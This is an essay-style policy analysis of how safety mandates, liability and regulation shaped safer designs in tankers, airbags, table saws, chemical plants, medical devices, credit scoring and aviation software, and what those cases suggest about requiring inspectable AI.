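In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez*, a single-hulled tanker, ran aground in Alaska and spilled around 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The act required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls and older single-hulled ships to leave service on a timetable that ran to 2015. The timetable let owners get some use out of existing ships before replacing them.

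The National Research Council notes that most earlier rules on oil spills had come from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping. This time the United States acted first, and the international body followed with rules for new and existing tankers. By 1998 double hulls were the industry standard. The Act covered foreign ships that called at American ports, so owners who wanted to serve the world's largest oil importer had a strong incentive to order ships that met its requirements.

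This happened even though no small group of companies controlled the industry. The National Research Council found that the largest owner had less than 5% of total supply and that new firms could enter easily. Port officials could control thousands of separately owned ships because each one had to dock, and any inspector could tell whether it had two hulls.

Freight rates were the main influence on when owners ordered and scrapped ships. A rule that covers every tanker on a route lets owners recover the cost of safer ships through higher rates, because no competitor can undercut them with a single-hulled ship. But when the market has too many ships, owners may have to bear the cost themselves for years.

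The choice of design is more controversial. Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991) reports that none of the 17 tanker designs in one study was best in every accident, though the double hull was among the best for its cost. The international rules accepted some alternatives, such as a horizontal deck that divides the cargo tanks, but American law did not. The strict American rule made compliance easy to check but gave shipbuilders little reason to develop anything better.

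### Airbags

Airbags became standard only after about two decades of political conflict. The federal government first proposed in 1969 that cars should have passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. These were needed because, as *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) notes, fewer than 20% of people in cars wore seat belts. Early airbags worked, but when General Motors offered them as an option in the mid-1970s, it sold only about 10,000 cars with them.

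In 1977 the Department of Transportation decided to require airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, starting with some 1982 models. Arnould and Grabowski found a strong economic case for the belts but a more mixed one for airbags. Manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly belts that drivers could permanently detach. The Reagan administration scrapped the rule in 1981, partly because it expected people to detach the belts.

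The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983. The judges reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, the department should at least have considered requiring airbags. A new rule phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

By then buyers had become more willing to pay for airbags as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends, according to *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995). The paper concludes that manufacturers offered airbags because customers wanted them and that the market worked efficiently. This understates the law's role, because the 1984 rule had put many of those airbags on the road, and without them people would have heard fewer such stories. Still, the change in buyers' attitudes helps to explain why manufacturers stopped fighting the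 mandate.

The overall effect of airbags on road safety was harder to establish. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, followed individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers responded to the extra protection by driving faster. Airbags may still make crashes less severe, since they can't prevent collisions, and turning a death into a broken arm leaves the number of people hurt unchanged. But estimates of *p* − *q*, the difference in how often two designs cause harm, can be wrong if people take less care with the safer design. For example, a bank that buys a readable lending model because it is safer may then check fewer of the model's decisions.

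The 1977 rule allowed several designs, and companies chose the cheapest one that met its wording, even though that design would have done little in practice.

### The saw that rivals would not copy

A safer table saw design has existed for over 20 years but is still not mandatory. Around 2000 Stephen Gass, an American patent lawyer and amateur woodworker, invented a saw that passes a small electrical signal through its blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal and releases a brake that stops the blade within milliseconds, leaving the user with a nick instead of a lost finger.

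Gass offered to license the invention to the major toolmakers. When they declined, he founded SawStop. In 2003 he asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, to require such a system on all table saws. The makers objected to the royalties and to the cost of redesigning cheap, light saws. They may also have worried that selling one model with the brake would make every model without it look defective in court.

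A consumer group that was campaigning for the table saw safety rule estimated that saw blades injure 54,850 Americans a year and cause 4,000 amputations, at a cost of over $4bn (Woodworking Network, *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*).

Injured saw users sued on the grounds that a safer design, with a brake, was available. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5m to Carlos Osorio, who had badly cut his hand on a saw sold under the Ryobi name, and an appeals court upheld the award. Lawsuits did not make the brake standard, even in a setting that should have favoured liability, with the safer product already on sale and the toolmakers able to pay.

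A rough calculation suggests why. If annual harm is $4bn, a $1.5m award covers less than 0.04% of it, and 100 such awards a year would cover under 4%. Most victims never sue, and some who sue lose their cases because they removed a guard or used the saw carelessly. The share of the harm that the maker expects to pay, *s* in the choice condition, was far too small.

Patents made matters worse. When Bosch released a saw with its own finger-saving system, SawStop sued for patent infringement, and in 2017 a federal trade agency barred imports of the Bosch saw. SawStop, the company that most wanted a mandate, therefore also stood to profit from one.

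The CPSC began work on a rule in October 2011 and proposed one in 2017. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal (CPSC, 2025), and it formally did so on 29 September. Any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal. The CPSC said it had prevented a monopoly, because the rule would have mandated one company's patented technology. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also opposed the rule.

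The objection had weakened by then. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that some of SawStop's patents had expired and that the company had agreed in February 2024 to share a key remaining patent if the rule passed. Other firms had developed safety systems that avoid the patents, including some that use AI and optical sensors to detect a hand near the blade. SawStop's offer came more than 20 years after the original petition, and an earlier offer might have removed the best argument against a mandate. A government that wants to require a verifiable AI design would face the same problem if one start-up held the essential patents.

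### Chemical plants that had to consider safer designs

The safety principle closest to safe-by-design AI comes from the chemical industry. Engineers call a plant inherently safer if it removes or reduces a hazard instead of relying on equipment to contain it. For example, a waterworks that stores chlorine gas can add leak detectors, or it can switch to sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, which cannot drift across a town as a toxic cloud.

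Contra Costa County, an industrial area near San Francisco, passed an ordinance on safer designs after a series of accidents. *Applying Inherently Safer Systems*, a conference paper on the county's experience, says that three accidents killed six people and that over 20,000 people sought medical attention after one release. From January 1999, the county's refineries and chemical plants had to consider inherently safer systems. *Regulating Inherent Safety* calls the county the first American jurisdiction to require plants both to review such systems and to make changes based on the reviews.

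A law that only requires a company to consider a safer design largely leaves the company to decide whether to adopt it. In 2012 a corroded pipe caused a large fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, a Contra Costa County city that has its own version of the county's ordinance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2018) says that a more demanding analysis could have identified the need for pipes made of a more corrosion-resistant metal. The county tightened its ordinance in June 2014. The wording published by Contra Costa Health Services requires inherently safer systems "to the greatest extent feasible" in new plants and major changes. To reject such a system on financial grounds, a company must show that the financial impact would make it impractical, not just that it would raise costs or reduce profits.

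The county also evaluates the ordinance regularly. Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022) covers audits and major accidents. But a fall in accidents would not show how much safer design had contributed, because the same plants are subject to several other safety programmes.

New Jersey's rule is weaker because it requires plants to review safer technologies and report the results, but not to adopt any of them. PEER, a campaign group, says the chemical industry praised the rule and unions condemned it. The state has published figures on what plants did in response. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010) covers the first reviews, and *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022) covers those from 2016 to mid-2021.

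| | First reviews | 2016 to mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that reported | 85 | 91 |
| Plants that made or planned changes | 41 (48%) | 37 (41%) |
| Total changes | 143 | 118 |
| Plants that eliminated a hazardous substance | 2 | 0 |

The state considers these results a success. Some of the changes altered a plant's basic process. For example, one plant stopped storing acetylene in bulk and began making it on site as needed. But many of the listed measures are ordinary safeguards, including leak detectors, warning labels, closed-circuit television and automatic shut-off valves. Both plants that eliminated a hazardous substance were waterworks that replaced chlorine.

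Plants usually rejected the larger changes because of cost. One refinery identified alternatives to hydrogen fluoride, which can form a toxic cloud, but decided they were too expensive. Some food manufacturers had better reasons for keeping ammonia as a refrigerant. They pointed out that certain substitutes damage the climate or the ozone layer, and that carbon dioxide systems run at higher pressure and bring a risk of suffocation.

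The figures have no comparison group, so some plants may have made these changes anyway. They also undercount the rule's successes, because a plant that eliminates its hazardous substances leaves the programme and does not appear in later reports. Even so, two plants out of 85 is a very low rate of replacement for a rule meant to promote safer design. Rudin's milder proposal, under which sellers of opaque models would report how accurate interpretable ones are, is a similar review requirement. New Jersey's experience suggests it would produce many reports, some extra safeguards and few changes of architecture.

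### Five conditions

Five circumstances could explain why some of these laws worked better than others: a working safer design existed, officials could easily check compliance, few producers had to comply, the law covered imports, and a disaster had created political will. The last column of the table gives the kind of change that resulted, or for saws would have resulted.

| Case | Working design | Easy to check | Few producers | Imports covered | Disaster | Kind of change |
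|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplers and air brakes | Yes | Yes | No | Not an issue | No, a steady toll | New architecture for coupling and braking |
| Catalytic converters | Not proven at scale | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No, persistent smog | Added device |
| Double hulls | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | New architecture |
| Airbags | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a steady toll | Added device |
| SawStop | Yes, but patented | Yes | Fairly few | Yes, as proposed | No | Added device |
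| Safer chemical plants | At some plants | No | Yes, locally | No | In Contra Costa | Mostly added devices |

Easy checking is the feature most closely linked to success. Compliance was easy to check under all four successful laws but hard to check under the chemical rules, because an inspector must understand a whole plant to judge whether a safer process is feasible. Easy checking was not enough for table saws, however, and even a seemingly objective test can be cheated. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an exhaust test and reduce their emissions only while it lasted.

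Having a small number of producers seems less important. Tanker design changed even though tankers had many owners, because all tankers had to use ports. A disaster does not seem necessary either, since the laws on couplers, converters and airbags followed years of routine harm. Contra Costa had a series of serious accidents, yet the county initially required companies only to consider safer designs.

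Imports matter more than they appear to in the table. An imported car has to meet American emission rules, but a chemical plant in another state can compete with New Jersey's plants without meeting New Jersey's rules. That gives New Jersey a reason to require little of its plants.

### Why famous successes mislead

People who argue that safety laws work tend to cite cases like couplers and catalytic converters, which are famous because the laws worked. A fairer test would take every safer design that legislators seriously considered in some period and count how many became standard. Table saws and chemical plants add disappointing results, but six cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially when anyone choosing the conditions already knows how the cases turned out.

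Legislators also tend to choose mandates that look achievable. Railways were already fitting couplers when Congress acted, and buyers were becoming more willing to accept airbags by 1991. The rise in uptake after a law therefore overstates what the law achieved. Designs that were too expensive or too far from ready rarely reached a vote, so they are missing from the record, and safer designs for frontier AI might be just as expensive or unready.

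The histories are also weak evidence on cost. Before a law passes, companies have reason to exaggerate what it will cost them, as the warnings about converters show. After it passes, everyone sells the safer design, so no unregulated price remains for comparison. A product's price can fall over time and still be higher than it would have been without the safety requirement.

These cases differ from AI mainly in that the less safe design did not have an advantage that kept growing. A single-hulled tanker was cheaper to build in 1990, but it did not become much more useful each year after that. Couplers and air brakes, which were the safer designs, became more valuable as trains got heavier. The cases therefore show that law can overcome a fixed cost, which is consistent with the competitiveness argument. They do not test the argument's claim about designs that gain more and more from computing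 power.

### Which conditions AI meets

AI that makes predictions from tables of data meets the first two conditions fairly well, because accurate inspectable models exist and an official can see whether a lender uses a readable scorecard. Fully readable language models are still far too expensive for commercial use, so a law requiring frontier models to be readable would be technology-forcing. It would demand much more than the Clean Air Act did, because carmakers could comply by adding a catalytic converter without replacing the engine.

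Compliance would also be harder to check. An inspector could confirm that a language model has a layer of named concepts, as one can confirm that a ship has two hulls. But the layer is useful only if its labels are accurate, unlike a second hull, which works whether or not anybody understands it. If the law relied on tests of behaviour instead, a developer could tune its system to the tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

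Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a rule for providers would meet the third condition. But a rule for everyone who adapts or uses such models would cover a vast number of businesses, and AI has no equivalent of a port where they all have to stop. Similarly, a government can control what foreign companies sell to its banks and hospitals, but has much less control over a model that people can download.

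Political will can change quickly. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and it could require double hulls that soon because shipyards already knew how to build them. If an AI disaster created the same urgency before anyone had a workable inspectable design for general-purpose systems, legislators would have to choose between a ban and more testing, filters and monitoring for opaque models.

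## Statistical studies of how liability and regulation steer invention

History can't show what would have happened if a law hadn't passed. Economists can get closer to an answer by comparing inventions affected by a change in law or risk with similar inventions that weren't. They usually count patents, because a patent records when someone applied for it, where the inventor lives and what the invention does. Patents measure inventive effort, so a rise in patents on safety technology doesn't show that products became safer or that customers bought them.

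### Liability costs and research spending

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s, using the cost of product liability insurance as a measure of each firm's exposure to lawsuits. At the sample average, liability costs were associated with a 15% higher research intensity, meaning research spending relative to sales. The relationship was positive at low and moderate liability costs but negative at very high ones. It was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with firms responding to American courts' growing willingness to hold them liable for defective designs.

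The main weakness is that the study compares different firms, rather than the same firms before and after a change in the law. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, notes that industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to their sales. So perhaps new products attract lawsuits, rather than lawsuits leading firms to develop new products. Viscusi accepts that it is hard to tell which causes which. Product research may also have nothing to do with safety.

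Viscusi argues from the negative relationship at high costs that a firm expecting very large liability often does best to withdraw a product or never launch it. He also thinks that unpredictable awards give designers little guidance. By 2008, there had been 100 American punitive awards of at least $100m, and in his view they bore little relation to any principle for making products safer. This unpredictability is a problem for Weil's proposal to use punitive damages against catastrophic AI risk, because a developer can respond sensibly only if it can predict roughly how a court will estimate that risk.

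### Damage caps and medical devices

Many American states cap the damages that injured people can recover for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, used these caps to test how invention changes when doctors face less liability. They matched medical-instrument patents from 1985 to 2005 to the inventors' home states and found that patenting was about 14% lower when a cap was in force. Most of the fall came more than five years after a cap was introduced. Patents on non-medical measuring and testing instruments did not fall, which suggests that the states with caps weren't simply becoming less inventive.

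Their explanation is that doctors buy some devices partly to avoid being sued. In their model, a technology's value to a doctor is

*b* − *c* × *r*,

where *b* is the expected benefit to the patient, *r* is the risk of a bad outcome and *c* is what a bad outcome is expected to cost the doctor. Suppose the standard device has a benefit of 0.6 and a risk of 0.5, while a new one has a benefit of 0.5 and a risk of 0.2. If *c* is 1, the new device is worth 0.3 to the doctor and the standard one only 0.1. If a cap reduces *c* to 0.2, the new device is worth 0.46 and the standard one 0.50, so the inventor of the safer device loses the sale.

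The same cap makes doctors more willing to buy devices that are riskier but more useful, so in theory caps could either increase or reduce invention. The fall in patents suggests that the loss of defensive purchases mattered more. The fall was concentrated in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, with little effect in fields where they rarely do, such as dentistry.

A hospital or bank that is liable for its decisions might similarly prefer AI that it can check, which would give developers a reason to build it. But the effect may not be as large for AI, because much of the fall in patenting came from practising doctors who also invented devices and lived in the states that passed the caps, and bank managers rarely design their own AI models. The caps also had no significant effect on the most valuable patents, measured by how often later patents cited them. If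 the same is true of AI, making buyers liable might lead to many useful refinements but not to the breakthrough that inspectable general-purpose systems need.

### Scanner overdoses

The closest test of whether a perceived danger leads to safer designs comes from CT scanners. In late 2009, the American media reported extensively on accidents in which scanners gave patients too much radiation. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo used patents and US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) product clearances to compare radiation devices with other medical devices before and after this publicity. Manufacturers developed more technology to reduce radiation risk and released more new products.

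This is better evidence than the damage caps provide, because the technologies directly addressed the danger that had worried people. But the news changed how buyers saw the risk and left the law unchanged, so this is stronger evidence of what buyers can achieve than of what courts can.

Regulators may also have contributed. The *Online Appendices* to the study show that the FDA began to take much longer to approve radiation devices than comparable products. Delay alone should have reduced the number of new products, so it can't explain the increase. But the prospect of closer FDA scrutiny, as well as demand from hospitals, may have led manufacturers to add safety features.

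Radiation dose is also unusually easy to measure. A hospital can compare the doses of two scanners that produce equally good images, but a company choosing between two chatbots has no comparable measure of the risk of a serious failure. Manufacturers could also keep selling CT scanners while reducing the dose needed for a good image or adding a warning for the operator, though a warning is only a safeguard on the existing machine.

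In a later article for managers, *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2023) point out that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and how well they protect the manufacturer in court. Inspectable AI could appeal to customers but weaken the manufacturer's position in court, because a readable record of a mistake helps the victim prove a case. Suppose that, in the running example, victims can prove all their cases against the inspectable design but only 30% of those against the opaque one. The firm then expects to keep $8.5m a year with the inspectable design and $9.4m with the opaque one. The opaque design's $0.9m advantage is almost as large as it was without liability.

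### Fuel prices and clean cars

CT scanner manufacturers could keep their basic technology, but carmakers had to choose between improving petrol and diesel engines and replacing them. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied this choice in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, using patents from 80 countries over several decades. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty.

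Fuel prices, including tax, vary between countries, and carmakers depend on different countries for their sales, so the researchers could compare firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year. A 10% higher price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and a smaller percentage drop in dirty ones. The main weakness is that governments that tax fuel heavily may also encourage clean cars in other ways, though the researchers tried to account for this.

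A firm's past research also affected what it invented next. Firms with many clean patents tended to produce more clean ones, and those with many dirty patents tended to keep working on combustion engines. Research by other inventors in the same places had a similar effect. This supports Acemoglu and colleagues' theory that an early lead in research tends to continue.

The companies best able to build frontier AI have also done the most research on opaque systems. If they behave like carmakers, a charge on opaque designs would increase research on inspectable ones, but much of that research might happen at specialist firms while the largest developers kept improving their existing opaque systems.

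Fuel prices are also much more predictable than liability. Drivers pay them every week, and a carmaker can estimate what a more efficient car will save its customers. An AI developer may go for years without a lawsuit and then face an enormous one. Even the steady pressure of fuel prices did not quickly change what people drove, and almost nobody owned an electric car in 2005, when the study's data ended.

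### Fewer products without fewer patents

Patent counts can also fail to show a fall in innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) linked lawsuits against leading medical-device companies to the new products those companies introduced. It reports that companies that were sued introduced fewer new products, as did other companies selling the same kind of device, but the companies did not patent less. The decline in new products did not spread to other kinds of device.

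Liability's effects on safety can differ from its effects on invention. Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who compared accidental deaths, excluding those on the roads, in states that did and didn't limit liability. They estimated that such limits, including damage caps, prevented about 24,000 deaths between 1981 and 2000. Viscusi concludes that reducing liability makes people safer. His conclusion is too strong for a comparison between states that chose their own laws, but it is compatible with the fall in medical-device patents. Caps might discourage the invention of defensive devices and still save lives, for example by making medical care cheaper.

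### The suppliers that left medical implants

The clearest evidence that liability can do harm comes from a case in which it reached DuPont, a chemical company that earned almost nothing from the product. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of DuPont material. Many of the implants broke up or damaged the bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits.

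Patients then sued DuPont, which still had money. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that the company faced 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost over $40m. It had earned only a few thousand dollars in revenue from the jaw implants, at five cents an implant.

Similar litigation over silicone breast implants led DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning to stop selling material for permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves and pacemakers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

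A simple model shows why a supplier might leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose a material costs nothing to produce, and the values buyers place on it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging 0.5, and half the buyers pay. If each sale brings an expected liability of 0.5, the best price is 0.75, and only a quarter of the buyers pay. Once the expected liability reaches 1, no buyer will pay more than that, so the supplier leaves. If it makes most of its money in other markets, it loses very little by leaving.

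Galasso and Luo measured the fall in implant patenting by comparing American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They divided the patents into narrow technical categories and left out jaw and breast implants. Before 1990, implant categories averaged about half a patent a year fewer than the others. From 1990, the other categories averaged 2.06 patents a year, so implant categories would have averaged about 1.54 if that gap had stayed the same. They averaged about 0.56 fewer, which is 36% below the expected figure.

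Several findings suggest that neither patients' fear of implants nor implant makers' increased worry about being sued themselves was the main reason patents fell. The number of implant operations did not fall relative to other procedures. American firms' patents fell much more than those of foreign firms, which sold to the same patients and faced the same courts but could more easily buy materials outside the United States. The chemical companies did not reduce their own research on the materials involved.

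Small and large implant makers both patented less, and some of the lost inventions would have been among the most valuable. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1bn a year. This figure doesn't fully account for the injuries that some of those devices would have caused, so it doesn't measure the net harm.

In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants unless they had helped design, test or make the implant, or had supplied a defective material. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. The exemption probably helped, but implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering them stronger guarantees against lawsuits.

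In the choice condition, a firm can sell either of two designs or neither. Under full liability, the inspectable design in the running example has an expected liability of $0.5m a year. A firm that could earn only $0.4m from a particular use would leave that market, even though it had the safer design ready to sell.

### Whether AI providers would behave like DuPont

Moderate liability seems able to steer invention, especially when firms can predict what they will pay and can feasibly develop a safer design. Liability that far exceeds a company's earnings from a use is more likely to make the company abandon that use. No one appears to have tested this on AI or software firms. Patents would be a poor measure, because AI companies often publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

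Galasso and Luo name AI as a field in which suppliers might withdraw. They expect withdrawal where a rich company sells a general-purpose input to many small firms that could go bankrupt, and where the harm is hard to predict and it is hard to agree in advance who will pay for it. Much of the market for general-purpose AI models fits this description. Suppose a start-up pays $5,000 a year for access to a model and uses it to recommend drug doses. If the start-up could not pay for a fatal mistake, the patient's family would have a strong reason to sue the provider, which would therefore have a good reason to forbid medical uses.

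But DuPont supplied an inert material, and Vitek decided how to make an implant from it. An AI provider chooses the architecture and trains the model, so it determines much of the behaviour that causes harm. If the provider runs the model on its own computers, it can also monitor customers, correct faults and cut off dangerous uses. An exemption like the one for implant suppliers would therefore protect the company best placed to choose a safer design.

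AI is also the provider's main business, whereas implants were a negligible part of DuPont's. A provider could stop offering dose recommendations without losing much, but it couldn't give up every use that might lead to a lawsuit. Liability that covered most uses would therefore put more pressure on the provider to make its design safer than liability for a few specialised uses would.

A single American state may find it hard to exert that pressure. Seabury (2014) and three co-authors studied drug companies, which sell the same drugs nationwide, and the doctors who prescribe those drugs. They argue that when a small state moves liability from doctors to manufacturers, the manufacturers may change nothing, while the doctors face less liability and prescribe more. Likewise, if a state moved liability from local businesses to a national AI provider, those businesses might use a risky model more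 freely.

Withdrawal by AI providers could sometimes help safer designs. If providers stopped letting lenders use general-purpose models, lenders could turn to inspectable scoring models that are about as accurate as opaque ones. But no inspectable system can yet replace a general-purpose model for a task such as summarising a patient's medical history. If providers withdrew from that kind of work, some customers would do without AI, while others might turn to an opaque model from a foreign company with no assets that an American court could seize. Implant makers similarly looked abroad for materials, because suppliers with few American assets or sales had less to fear from American lawsuits.

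## Inspectable and verified software in lending, aviation, railways and driverless cars

Since the 1970s, Congress has required American lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, which gives lenders a legal reason to understand their scoring models. Aircraft makers must show that flight software meets its requirements. The Paris metro wanted proof that the software for its first fully driverless line was correct. American authorities judge driverless cars largely by how they behave on the road. Companies have worked under these rules long enough to show which designs each kind favours.

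### Giving reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the rule, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must name even a factor whose relevance isn't obvious, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it need not explain how or why the factor counted, so it can give the reason simply as "length of residence".

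This is easy with a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for payment history, where the average applicant gets 75, and 35 points for length of credit history, where the average is 45. One method in the commentary ranks factors by how far the applicant falls below the average, so the lender would list payment history first (45 points below) and length of credit history second (10 below).

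The commentary also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results. This leaves room for post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an opaque model's output afterwards. Many firms use Shapley values, which come from game theory. This method adds the applicant's characteristics one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes to the prediction.

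FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of a model that treats late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. With made-up numbers, suppose the model starts from a 5% chance of default. Late payments alone raise it to 8%, a large mortgage alone leaves it at 5%, and the two together raise it to 20%. The Shapley values, in percentage points, are

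late payments: ½ × (8 − 5) + ½ × (20 − 5) = 9

large mortgage: ½ × (5 − 5) + ½ × (20 − 8) = 6.

The two values add up to the 15-point increase, and the lender can list late payments first and the mortgage second. The applicant would not learn that the size of the mortgage mattered only because of the late payments. FinRegLab warns that even disclosing the combination could mislead borrowers, who might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

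If a model only adds points, the same calculation gives exactly each factor's distance from the average. Shapley values therefore extend the commentary's method to models in which factors interact. This may be one reason why a rule that suits scorecards has not kept out more complicated models.

### The American rules in 2026

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular that came close to being a rule about architecture. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that it barred lenders from using complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with a later one on the same duty and dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes such guidance as generally non-binding, and the withdrawal left Regulation B in place. But the bureau also announced that it would enforce only what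 statutes required it to, so a lender with poor explanations now faces less risk of enforcement by the bureau.

Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, claims that the bureau restated this duty in a May 2026 circular. That claim is unconfirmed, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies with or without the circular.

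Bank supervisors separately influence design through guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the guidance they had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats complexity as a source of risk, which slightly favours simple designs. But it accepts that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory, so a bank can validate a model that nobody fully understands.

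The new guidance is also weak. It applies mainly to banks with over $30bn in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded 1997 examination guidance specifically on credit scoring models.

The guidance excludes both the simplest software and the least readable. Fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them don't count as models. Generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, are excluded because they are new and changing quickly. Banks must choose their own controls for these systems. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information about them.

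### How lenders met the duty

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, found that some lenders limit a model's complexity before training it, some explain a complex model afterwards, and some do both. A typical limit prevents an extra missed payment from improving an applicant's score. This rules out some absurd results but doesn't make the whole model readable.

FinRegLab and two Stanford professors built four credit-card models to test whether post-hoc explanations work. The models ranged from a logistic regression with more than 40 inputs to a neural network with several hundred. They applied explanation tools from seven vendors and several open-source tools. For each tool, they altered the inputs it had identified as important and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

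The best tools picked inputs that mattered more than random or closely related ones. With the worst tools, changing the supposedly important inputs sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction. The difference between good and bad tools was largest on complex models, where lenders most need them, and no tool was best at every regulatory task. Mastercard's philanthropic arm and JPMorgan Chase helped pay for the work, and both companies have an interest in new lending technology, but the mixed results don't read like advocacy. The test's more basic limitation is that finding an influential input is much easier than describing how the model combined it with hundreds of others.

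The project also found that explanation was not the best tool for reducing racial disparities in lending. Lenders have traditionally looked for the inputs that contribute most to the disparities and removed or adjusted them. In FinRegLab's tests, this made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models found options both fairer and more accurate than the traditional fixes, without anyone having to understand the models' inner workings first. American lenders now have less reason to run such searches, because one of the July 2026 amendments that Cooley describes removed the test under which a neutral-looking criterion could violate the Act because of its effects.

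There seems to be no public count of the kinds of model that American lenders use. British figures show what regulated firms choose, though they cover every use of AI in finance and British firms are not subject to the American duty. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. Gradient boosting, the usually opaque method behind XGBoost and LightGBM, made up 32% of AI uses, far more than any other method. Among firms that used AI, 81% used some method of explanation and 64% used Shapley values. Yet 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood their systems, mainly because they had bought them from other companies.

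The next survey appeared in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in use. In 2024, the large general-purpose models behind it accounted for 17% of uses. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the surveys covered different firms and used different questions, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but the shift towards opaque systems looks too large for those differences to explain. Firms were much more cautious about what they let these systems decide, and fewer than 10% of respondents had deployed or planned AI agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

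The FCA doesn't discourage opaque models as such. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, and criticises firms that focus on explaining how a model works instead of showing that customers get good results.

In America, vendors now compete to sell explanations. Zest AI (2025), which sells technology for machine-learning credit models, argues against competitors' "so-called 'interpretable' models" and claims that its own explanations are accurate, while inferior methods can lead to false notices. This is a sales document, but it suggests that the duty to explain created demand for better explanations as well as for simpler models.

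The duty to give reasons has probably slowed the spread of opaque lending models and led lenders to constrain some of them, but it has not limited the market to inspectable ones. This counts against Holtman's suggestion that a duty to explain often forces companies to give up neural networks. Lending should have been an easy case for inspectable models, because they are about as accurate as opaque ones on tables of data.

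### Evidence before flight

An airliner's software has to satisfy regulators before the aircraft carries passengers. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. American and European regulators accept it as a way to show that software is fit for flight. The worse the possible effects of a failure, the more evidence the standard requires.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
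|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Each outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

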